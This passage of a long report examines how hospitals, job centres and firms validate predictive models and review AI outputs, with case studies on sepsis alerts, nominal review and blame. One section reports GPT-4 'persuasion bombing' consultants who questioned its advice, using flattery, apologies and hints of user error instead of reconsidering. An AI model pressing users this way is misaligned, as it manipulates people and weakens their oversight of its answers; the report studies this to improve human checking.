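0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

By the vendor's figures, the tool is equally good in both hospitals. But nurses should expect most alerts to be real at Hospital A and nearly three in four to be false at Hospital B. A vendor that tested only at Hospital A could truthfully advertise the 67%.

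Hospital B needs to run the trial rather than just put its own 2% into the formula, because the 90% and the 5% can also differ between hospitals, which treat different patients and record their data differently. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model, the cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer cases than it expected.

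Checking false alarms takes little data. If Hospital B reviews 100 alerts and finds that 27 are right, the true figure is probably between 19% and 36%, which is precise enough to plan staffing. Missed cases are harder to count because somebody has to look for them among the patients the tool did not flag, and 1,000 patients include only 20 true cases. If the tool catches 18 of those 20, its catch rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. A small hospital may therefore have to pool its results with others to learn how many cases a tool misses.

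### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic developed its first sepsis model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, so a hospital that wanted references from other users could have found many.

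Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. At the cut-off used in the test, the model flagged 22 of these (33%) and missed 44. It also flagged about 159 of the stays without sepsis (17%), so only 12% of its alerts were right. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from other tests of the model.

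Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so, like Sepsis Watch, it may have been partly picking up what doctors already suspected.

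The first model also performed poorly at some hospitals outside Michigan. In another study that Patel and colleagues include, its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network.

Epic released the second version in November 2022 and based it on a clinical definition of sepsis. In their 2026 test, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. With cut-offs set to catch 60% of cases, 7–14% of the old version's alerts were right, compared with 13–26% of the new one's. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, which are signs that they already suspected sepsis.

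So the new version is much better, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original. An organisation that had never tested the original on its own patients would have had little reason to switch quickly.

Epic's other models show that vendors' figures aren't always too high. Patel and colleagues combined outside tests from 22 studies and compared them with Epic's own results:

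| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Some of these comparisons are a little unfair to Epic. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients, while the third, of people aged 65 or older, found an AUC of 0.82. But a buyer could not have told from Epic's figures that the deterioration model would match its advertised accuracy and the first sepsis model would fall far short.

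### How many hospitals test models on their own patients?

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a national survey from 2023. Healthcare Dive reports that they found 65% of hospitals used predictive models, 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

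Testing became more common in 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals with predictive models that year had tested all or most of them for accuracy and 57% for bias, and 58% monitored all or most of them after launch. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 47% of hospitals with models did all three checks on most of their models, and 33% did none of them.

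*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports from the 2025 survey that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. It gives no figures for local testing, so the 2024 figures appear to be the latest national ones.

These figures probably make testing look more thorough than it is. The survey asked whether a hospital had evaluated its models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if only another hospital in its group had done the evaluation. That might reveal little about how a model performs at the hospital answering, as the first sepsis model's results across the nine networked hospitals show. The survey also didn't ask how good the tests were.

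In 2026, UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system that has built its own platform for testing AI, surveyed health system leaders with the research firm KLAS. It reports that 92% of their organisations evaluated bought tools before using them, but only 44% had a dedicated environment for doing so (UPMC, 2026). These percentages are rough because the survey had only 25 respondents. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* adds that some organisations ran formal test cases with the vendor, while others held limited pilots.

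### Which hospitals lack the staff?

Independent hospitals test their predictive models least. In 2024, 41% of those with such models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in a larger system. The gap had grown since 2023, when the figures were 44% and 66%.

But only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models at all, compared with 86% of system members. Multiplying these figures shows that about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members were using models without having tested most of them. Since most US hospitals belong to a system, help aimed only at independent hospitals would miss most of the untested models.

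Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals which built their own models were more likely to test them than those that used their record system's models. This is understandable, because a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. But buyers need testing more, because they know less about how their models work.

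Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip testing for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Money is tighter at small hospitals. Advisory Board reports that the median small hospital gave AI governance and safety 2.3% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety, compared with 6.8% at large systems. Rural hospitals also have less data and weaker technical infrastructure, according to Brown and Davis's *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (2026). *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) adds staff turnover, since a hospital can lose somebody it has trained to oversee its models.

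A hospital without a data scientist could still have a nurse review 100 alerts. It would have more trouble finding the missed cases, correcting for gaps in the records or judging whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients. A larger hospital or a university could do that work for several small hospitals if those hospitals shared their data and used similar cut-offs.

### What secrecy hides and what a contract can secure

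An organisation can test a model locally even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The Michigan researchers needed only the scores from Epic's first model and the patients' records to find that it performed poorly.

Secrecy does more harm when a buyer wants to know why a model fails or whether it suits a new group of patients. To work that out, the buyer needs to know how the labels were defined, what inputs the model uses and what the patients in the training data were like. Vendors vary in how much of this they publish. The radiology managers learned from a regulatory filing who had labelled the ultrasound images, but one was frustrated at being unable to see who had labelled the bone age X-rays. Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two people from Epic as the source for the company's own results on its second sepsis model.

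Regulation can help buyers judge a model. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a US health department rule that required developers of certified health software to give users information for evaluating AI tools. The EU's AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems, though not before December 2027. Until then, a buyer can get this information only if the vendor volunteers it or the contract requires it.

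Many contracts apparently demand little. Newswire's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, a market-research press release, reports that six in ten AI contracts don't require any formal re-validation. It advises hospitals to choose vendors that will agree to:

- a silent trial like Duke's
- criteria, set before the trial, for going ahead or stopping
- notice of any change to the model
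- the option to stay on a fixed version
- a new validation after any major update.

This is sensible advice, but the press release is weak evidence that vendors accept such terms, especially from a small hospital with little bargaining power. The hospital should also ask for the score of every patient, including those the model did not flag, because otherwise it can't count missed cases. And it should ask for the right to share its results, so that other customers don't have to pay to discover the same fault.

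Public buyers have even more reason to insist on this, because they may have to justify the model to the people it affects. Yet government-owned hospitals were the least likely of any ownership type to test their models, according to Chang and colleagues' figures. In 2024, 53% of government-owned hospitals with predictive models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, compared with 72% of non-profit and 83% of for-profit hospitals. Lack of money may explain much of this, since many government hospitals are probably small.

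A public body that buys through a competitive tender can set its terms before it picks a vendor, when companies still have a reason to agree. It could require every bidder to run its model on the same past local cases, with the outcomes hidden. Before signing, the buyer could then compare how many of each model's alerts were right and how many cases it missed, and the bidders would not have to reveal their code.

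## How do workload, targets and blame change what staff do with outputs?

Staff who doubt an output will often accept it anyway if they have no time to check it, or if rejecting it means extra paperwork, a missed target or trouble with a supervisor. They may therefore accept nearly every output, even when the organisation has chosen the model carefully, tested it on local cases and told them how often it is wrong.

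### The clerks who changed one result in a hundred

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups. A clerk entered facts such as the person's age and how long they had been out of work, then interviewed them and matched each answer to an option on a menu. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. The software gave each item between 0 and 8 points and used the total to choose a group, which determined what help the person could apply for.

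Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people were in the first group, for those likely to find work quickly, 65% in the second, which received most of the help, and 33% in the third. The third group included people with chronic illnesses or addictions, and job centres had little to offer them in practice.

*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the system as a simple set of rules meant to advise staff, though the ministry kept the scoring rules confidential until a campaign group won access to them in court. Clerks could accept or refuse each result on screen. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* (April 2019) indicate that they accepted just over 99 in 100, mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

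The clerks accepted the system's results even though, in an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said it was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

In nominal review, a person formally approves each output without a real chance to judge it. Data protection law tries to rule this out by requiring meaningful human involvement, but rushed and careful approvals look the same in a computer log.

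Clerks can also disagree with the computer without the log showing it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, but others treated the result as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the person in front of them. A clerk could probably adjust the result by choosing a different answer from the menu, which would not count as an override. The figure of 1 in 100 may therefore understate how often clerks used their own judgement.

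The ministry had given clerks conflicting instructions. It wanted the system to be advisory, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, and every override made decisions less uniform. It had no direct authority over the local job centres, so it influenced them mainly through legislation and software.

The labour ministry's defence of profiling the unemployed is set out in *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), a judgment of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny). The ministry argued that profiling made help for the unemployed more effective and improved the use of public money, and that anyone unhappy with their group could ask the job centre to assess them again. It also said that a court would be poorly placed to review an unrecorded interview.

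The Tribunal agreed that the law did not need to provide a separate appeal. But it struck down the provision that let the ministry set the profiling rules by regulation, and the government then abandoned the system. The option of a new assessment was a weak safeguard because the unemployed person had to notice the mistake, and the same overworked job centre would reassess them.

### What is a check worth?

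Suppose that 2% of a model's outputs are wrong, a check catches 70% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs £500. On average, a check saves:

0.02 × 0.70 × £500 = £7

If the check costs £5 of an employee's time, it is worth doing. But at £20 an hour, that is 15 minutes, so an employee who receives 40 outputs a day would need ten hours to check them all. The organisation gains from the checks only if it hires enough people to do them.

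The same check looks much less attractive to the employee. Over 1,000 outputs, they would spend 250 hours catching 14 errors and would still miss six. If the £500 loss falls on a customer or another department, the employee gains nothing from the extra work and may get a warning for being slow.

Employers can face the same problem. If customers bear £400 of each £500 loss, a £5 check that saves £7 in total saves the employer only £1.40. An employer that cares only about its own costs will then skip the check. Making the employer compensate customers for errors would give it a reason to pay for checking.

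The £7 figure also holds only if staff never change a correct output to a wrong one. If each wrong change costs £500 too, staff who alter 4 in every 1,000 correct outputs would cancel nearly all of the £2 gain. People often made this mistake in the studies of human oversight that Ben Green reviewed.

Organisations can often do better by checking fewer outputs. Suppose the 1,000 outputs include 100 of a type that the model gets wrong 10% of the time, such as applications from self-employed people. Those 100 contain ten of the 20 errors:

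| | Errors | Average saving per check | Net gain from checking all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 difficult cases | 10 | £35 | £3,000 |
| 900 other cases | 10 | £3.89 | −£1,000 |

Checking only the difficult cases gains £3,000 and takes 25 hours, while checking everything gains £2,000 and takes 250. Staff should still check a few of the other cases at random, because the model may develop an unexpected fault. Somebody has to find out where the model fails and tell the people doing the checks, which is a much better use of a developer's time than urging everyone to be careful.

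A quick check can also be better than a thorough one. If a one-minute check costs 33p and catches 30% of errors, it saves £3, leaving a net gain of £2.67, which is more than the gain from the 15-minute check. The hurried breast radiologists who dismissed most marks at a glance may have been sensible to do so for the same reason, but nobody measured how many errors those glances caught.

### When only a rejection needs a reason

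The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases its staff should consider next for immigration action. *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024), by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also had longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with targets and a backlog would find it easier to approve recommendations than to examine them critically.

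If an official handles 60 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to explain each rejection, rejecting ten takes half an hour. An official who is certain that a recommendation is wrong will probably still write the explanation. The extra work is more likely to deter officials when they have only a vague doubt, which is when they most need to look again.

The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations from its IPIC tool and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It made these claims in a dispute over how much of its documents it had to publish, recorded in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). Accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system. The Home Office also says that IPIC follows fixed rules, is not trained on data, and recommends which cases to prioritise,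 not whether to grant an application or bail.

The regulator accepted this explanation when deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, but it did not test how carefully officials review recommendations.

Both accounts could be accurate, because officials may have no target for acceptances and still be under pressure to get through a certain number of cases. The Home Office's point about the casework system slightly weakens Privacy International's argument, because accepting a recommendation also creates work if the official goes ahead with the action. The two sides could settle much of this with figures on how often officials accept recommendations, how long they spend on each, and whether they reject fewer when they are busier. The Home Office tests a random sample of its data and rules every year, but that checks the tool, not the officials' reviews.

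In August 2025 Privacy International formally complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It argues that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review (Privacy International, 2025). Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims.

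Organisations have good reason to ask staff why they reject outputs, because data scientists can use the explanations to rebuild a model, as they did at the US conglomerate. Some organisations also make rejection harder on purpose, as Allegheny County did for its highest-risk reports, where a mistake could leave a child in danger.

An organisation that wants explanations without encouraging staff to accept outputs could have the software pick one case in ten before the employee decides, and ask for a reason whether the employee accepts or rejects the output. Rejecting an output would then take no more writing than accepting it. The organisation would get fewer explanations of rejections, but it would learn why staff accept outputs. It could offer an optional comment box for rejections in the other cases.

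### Targets and the tools that managers promote

A target for agreement with a model can force staff to accept errors. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 outputs wrong and managers want staff to override no more than 5. Even staff who could spot every error would have to let half of them through. Knowing that managers monitor overrides may have the same effect without a formal target, as it did for some of Allegheny's hotline staff.

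A high override rate is still worth investigating, because staff may be rejecting good outputs out of habit. To find out, a manager could take 50 recent overrides, have someone who doesn't know the model's recommendation judge each case again, and count how often the employee was right.

Professionals with more independence may ignore a tool that their managers promote. Angèle Christin (2017), in *Algorithms in Practice*, compared web newsrooms with US criminal courts. Editors had software that tracked how many people were reading each article, and judges, prosecutors and probation staff had scores estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. In both settings, the tools affected daily work much less than their promoters claimed, a gap Christin calls "decoupling".

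Staff resisted the tools in several ways. Some paid them little attention, and others openly criticised the data or methods behind them. Some gamed them, for instance by changing what they entered about a defendant until the software produced the score they thought was right.

Changing a model's inputs to get a preferred score does more damage than ignoring the score. A judge who ignores a score leaves it intact for others to use, but when a probation officer changes the inputs, the score reflects the officer's opinion while appearing to be the model's assessment. A colleague may then treat the score and the officer's opinion as separate evidence. The altered record may also end up in the data for the next version of the model. Staff have more reason to change inputs when official overrides are difficult, so strict limits on overrides could make the override log look better while making the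 data less accurate.

Christin studied how people used the tools, and could not tell whether the courts made better decisions by ignoring them. Later research supports the finding that officially promoting a tool may have little lasting effect. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined Kentucky, which had made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but gradually returned to their old habits.

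The Polish clerks and these judges had similar formal powers to depart from a score, but judges have far more protection from their managers. That protection probably explains some of the difference in how they behaved, though the tools and decisions differed too. *Angry Citizens and Black Belt Employees* (Justesen and Plesner, 2024) reviews research on whether staff depart from algorithms in practice. Some researchers argue that employers push staff to follow algorithms even when staff are formally free to decide otherwise. Others have watched employees overrule, reinterpret or ignore the outputs, including police officers who trusted their own knowledge of an area over the software.

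### Who checks when juniors run the tool?

Callen Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, studied how junior and senior investment bankers divided analytical work. Juniors used software to produce financial analyses, and seniors interpreted the results. The bankers treated the software as a "black box", relying on its output without using their expertise to examine how it worked.

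This division of labour can leave results poorly checked even when everyone is conscientious. The junior who chose the settings may lack the experience to see that a result is implausible, and the senior who has that experience may never learn what the software assumed. When a client is waiting, each has a reason to believe the other has checked the result, and the junior may not want to slow down a senior colleague with a question that might sound naive.

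A simple valuation shows how much a hidden assumption can matter. One common formula divides the cash a company is expected to produce next year by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which the cash is expected to grow. If the company will produce £10 million, investors want 8% and growth is 3%, the value is:

£10 million / (0.08 − 0.03) = £200 million

If growth is 2%, the value falls to £167 million. Suppose the software has filled in 3% because that is the industry average. The senior banker might know that this company has just lost its biggest customer and would reject the 3% immediately, but only if somebody mentioned that figure.

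The bank could require the junior to list at the top of the analysis the two or three assumptions that most affect the result, and to show how the result changes when each one does. This would take the junior a few minutes and give the senior banker something they could judge without learning to program.

### Who gets the blame?

Employees who expect blame for a wrong override may accept outputs they believe are wrong. Suppose that a clerk is 60% sure that an output is wrong, and that wrongly accepting it would do as much harm as wrongly overriding it. The clerk should override it. But suppose that supervisors punish a wrong override five times as severely as a wrong acceptance. On a scale where a wrong acceptance costs the clerk 1 point, the expected penalties are:

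- **Override:** 0.4 × 5 = 2
- **Accept:** 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The clerk is safer accepting the output unless they are more than 83% sure it is wrong. More training might help the clerk find more errors, but the clerk would still let many of them through.

Fear of blame can also make people cautious whatever the model recommends. A child welfare screener who fears being blamed for a child's death may order an investigation despite a low score. In either case, the employee makes the decision that is easiest to defend afterwards.

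Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Duke's sepsis nurses, has argued that people who work with automated systems have good reason to worry about blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person who had little control over a system can be blamed for its failure. Elish compares the person nearest the failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because that person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

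One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots made serious mistakes and lost control. But they had to take over suddenly, with confusing information, after automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Elish argues that accounts that focus on pilot error neglect how the whole system made failure likely.

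Nominal review creates the same conditions in an office. An employee signs every decision, but the employer sets the caseload and determines how hard it is to reject an output. If an error causes harm, the employer can blame the employee who signed.

Workers may blame the organisation for an AI error more than the employee closest to it. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 514 US workers in industries such as manufacturing and construction. Respondents read about a mistake in a safety procedure, and the survey randomly varied how the procedure had been written. When AI had drafted it without anyone reviewing it and someone was seriously injured, 56% of respondents blamed company leadership or the safety department, while only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document.

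The share who blamed leadership or the safety department was 49% when a person had written the procedure, and 39% when AI had drafted it and somebody had reviewed it. The share was 17 percentage points lower with a reviewed AI draft than with an unreviewed one. If much of that blame moved to the reviewer, the result would support Elish, but Human Resources Director doesn't report where it went.

The survey has other limits as a test of her argument. A company that sells workplace safety equipment ran it, and the respondents were workers judging an imaginary case. Managers deciding whether to discipline a real employee might answer differently. Only 18% of respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content, so many employees would not find out who was responsible until after an accident.

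A 2025 verdict divided responsibility in a more complicated way than Elish's argument might suggest. In August, a Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked away from the road to find a dropped phone. As Elish would expect, the jury assigned most of the responsibility (67%) to the driver, the nearest human, but it assigned the other 33% to Tesla. It also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

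In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist, after admitted or suspected use of AI. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the court referred lawyers to their professional regulators. It also called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, and warned that it would ask in future whether they had done so.

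The lawyers are a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because they could have looked up each judgment before relying on it. The Polish clerks would be a much better example, because they didn't have time to do the work their approval implied. Neither court had to decide what happens when an employer leaves an employee no realistic alternative to following an AI system's output, so these cases don't show that such an employee would be treated fairly.

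Employers may not know they have put staff in this position. In the safety survey, 74% of company leaders said somebody independently reviewed AI-drafted documents, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Leaders may know about reviews that others don't see, but safety professionals are the most likely to be doing those reviews. An employer could start by asking its reviewers how many outputs they can check properly in a day, then record who signs each decision and which manager sets the workload.

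## How do staff check text and analysis written by AI?

Organisations now use language models for legal drafts, market analyses and answers to employees' questions. Someone approving a report written by one may in effect have fifty outputs to judge, rather than the single output of a risk score, because each statement could be wrong. The people who check the results often have to work out for themselves which sentences to doubt.

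### Why text is harder to judge than a score

A hospital can count how many of a model's sepsis alerts were right, but no single accuracy figure does the same job for a report. Suppose that 98% of the statements a model writes are correct and that its errors are independent. The chance that a report of 50 statements contains no errors is:

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, or 36%

So nearly two reports in three would contain at least one mistake. Some mistakes, such as a wrong date in the background section, may be harmless, but a wrong notice period in a contract could be expensive.

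The mistakes also appear among correct statements. A reviewer who has found no errors in 30 sentences will expect the next one to be right, and it nearly always will be. The wording gives little sign of which sentence is wrong. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) asked 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to think aloud while they used AI tools to explore academic literature. The confident tone of the outputs made it harder for the participants to see which ones needed the most scrutiny, and they struggled to trace where the content came from. Their own workarounds often added mental effort to work that the tools were supposed to make easier.

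A researcher quoted by London Business School partly blames the training data, because people write much of the internet to persuade rather than to be accurate. That is plausible, but a model trained only on careful textbooks would presumably also write its mistakes in textbook style.

Different mistakes call for different checks:

| Mistake | Check that would find it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
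| The source does not exist | Search for it | Anyone with access to the right database |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | Read the relevant passage | Someone who can follow the source |
| A calculation is wrong | Redo it from the original figures | Anyone who has the figures and knows the method |
| Something important is missing | Go back to the original documents | Someone who knows what ought to be there |
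| The facts are right but the conclusion is wrong | Work through the alternatives | A specialist |

A missing fact is especially hard to notice. A contract summary that leaves out the penalty clause can still be accurate in every sentence, so a reviewer who checks only those sentences will approve it.

### An HR assistant and its users

In 2025 a technology company with more than 300,000 employees was introducing an AI assistant for questions about topics like leave, benefits and travel claims. The assistant searched the company's HR articles and, when it found enough material, wrote an answer with links to its sources. The old search tool, which only listed articles, stayed available. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten, six of whom helped run or introduce the new system.

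When an answer was poor, 19 of the 25 said they would rephrase the question. But employees do this only after noticing a problem, so they would miss a plausible mistake. Rephrasing would work better as a routine test. If the assistant gives 10 days' leave for one wording and 15 for another, at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers would be less informative, because both may come from the same article.

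Employees also checked answers against the old search tool or what they already knew. For complicated or personal questions, they asked colleagues, managers or HR. The assistant's product owner said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer," and described talking to several people before any big decision.

Thirteen of the 25 employees never or rarely clicked on the sources for the assistant's answers. This may be reasonable for some questions, since an employee who asks where to find a travel form will soon discover whether the answer was right. However, one interviewee thought colleagues trusted the assistant too much just because it was an internal company system. They may have assumed that HR had approved the answers, when HR had at most approved the source articles.

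Even the articles were sometimes out of date, badly labelled or poorly adapted to a particular country. An employee could click on the source, confirm that the answer matched it, and still be misinformed. HR is better placed than the employee to prevent this, because correcting an article fixes the answer for everyone who asks later. An employee who spots the mistake protects only themselves unless they report it.

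New employees didn't yet know the company's rules, so they seemed to have the most to gain from the assistant but would also be the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

The product owner said the company told users they could use AI, "but the risk is on you", and then wondered how to get people to use the assistant if they knew they were responsible. Employees can reasonably be responsible for describing their own circumstances correctly, but not for relying on an outdated article when they had no way of knowing it was outdated. The company could divide responsibility more fairly by promising to honour any answer that matched the linked article, and by showing who last reviewed the article and when.

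With so few respondents, the percentages are weak evidence about the rest of the workforce. The study also relied on people's own accounts of their checking and didn't measure how many wrong answers they caught.

### A checkpoint that takes one click

Software can make people stop before they accept a text, but making them read it is harder. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, tested a tool for writing systematic literature reviews, in which researchers search for all the relevant studies on a question and combine their findings. The tool used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to suggest research questions, write search terms and draft the review. At certain points, including the final report, it would not continue until the user had approved its work.

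In late 2025, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the tool for about 15 minutes each, then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two (35%) gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral and 19 gave a low rating. People who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust it more, though the link was modest.

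Islam and colleagues point out that some participants may have understood "additional" to mean any checking beyond the approvals already built into the tool, so this result doesn't show that a third of users would skip the checks. The researchers also didn't assess the quality of the summaries, so nobody knows how much trust the summaries deserved. Still, 15 minutes is too short to find out whether a literature review is accurate, so the high ratings can't have rested on much evidence.

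The design of the approval step is a bigger concern than the ratings. A user could pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, and the record would look the same whether or not they had read the draft, as it did with approvals in the Polish job centres. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort from users where a mistake would do the most harm. For instance, a user might have to open a cited paper or check specific claims against it before accepting a final report.

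The software could choose five claims at random and ask the user to mark the passage that supports each one. If one claim in ten were unsupported, checking five would have a 41% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim, and checking 20 would have an 88% chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a draft with many unsupported claims, but it won't reliably find a single error in a long draft.

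### What happens when users challenge an answer?

People can question a language model about its output, which they can't do with a risk score. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tried this, and called the result "persuasion bombing".

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for MIT's business school, describes the study. The consultants used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies.

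When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually supported it with more statistics and information. If they pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. If they kept going, the replies used a wider mix of techniques, including claims to credibility and talk of partnership. One reply apologised for the confusion but suggested that the consultant had failed to supply the financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

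Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. Walsh gives 72, while *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI, reports that none of 132 challenges led GPT-4 to reconsider. These figures would fit together if 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it. Each consultant would then have written about 18 prompts, which is more believable than 72 people writing 60 each. If this is right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged an answer, which should worry an employer at least as much as the replies the others received.

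Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that the study tested an old model and that its task may not have had a correct answer. An earlier experiment at BCG, by several of the same researchers, suggests that the task did have one. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a very similar problem, designed so that a careful reading of the interviews and the financial data pointed to one brand. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose that brand.

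The model's age is a better objection, since newer models may respond to challenges differently, but there is no sign that they have become less persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. In one experiment, AI raised nearly three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

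These were contests in persuasion, and an office assistant has a different job. The most useful finding for an office is probably that the AI's advantage seemed to come from how quickly it gave information and how much it gave. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and message length. So a consultant questioning an answer might do well to ask for two sentences and a page number instead of a fuller explanation.

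A model that backed down whenever someone objected would be no better, because it would abandon its correct answers too. The consultants couldn't judge whether the recommendation was right by whether the model stood firm or apologised. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat. For example, a consultant could calculate each brand's growth from the original spreadsheet in a few minutes, without relying on the model's arguments.

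Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave in. The 2023 experiment gives some idea of the danger, though it didn't isolate the effect of persuasion. Of the consultants who used GPT-4, 60% to 70% chose the right brand, compared with 84% of those who worked without it. GPT-4 users who had received a short introduction to using the model did worse than those who hadn't. Yet graders rated the written recommendations of GPT-4 users more highly, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged these recommendations by how well they read could have preferred a wrong one.

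### Can people recognise errors outside their own field?

The consultants in that experiment missed errors even in their normal kind of work. AI also lets people attempt work they were never trained for, and whether they can do it well seems to depend on how easily they can tell a good result from a bad one.

Non-developers can do relatively well with code written by AI. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (2024), Wiles and colleagues gave BCG consultants data-science tasks, including cleaning and combining data with Python code. On that task, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it, and reached 86% of the benchmark set by the firm's data scientists. Someone who can't write code can often still see that a program has crashed or produced an empty table, and can paste the error message back into the chat. They are much less likely to notice an error when the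 program runs normally but counts some customers twice.

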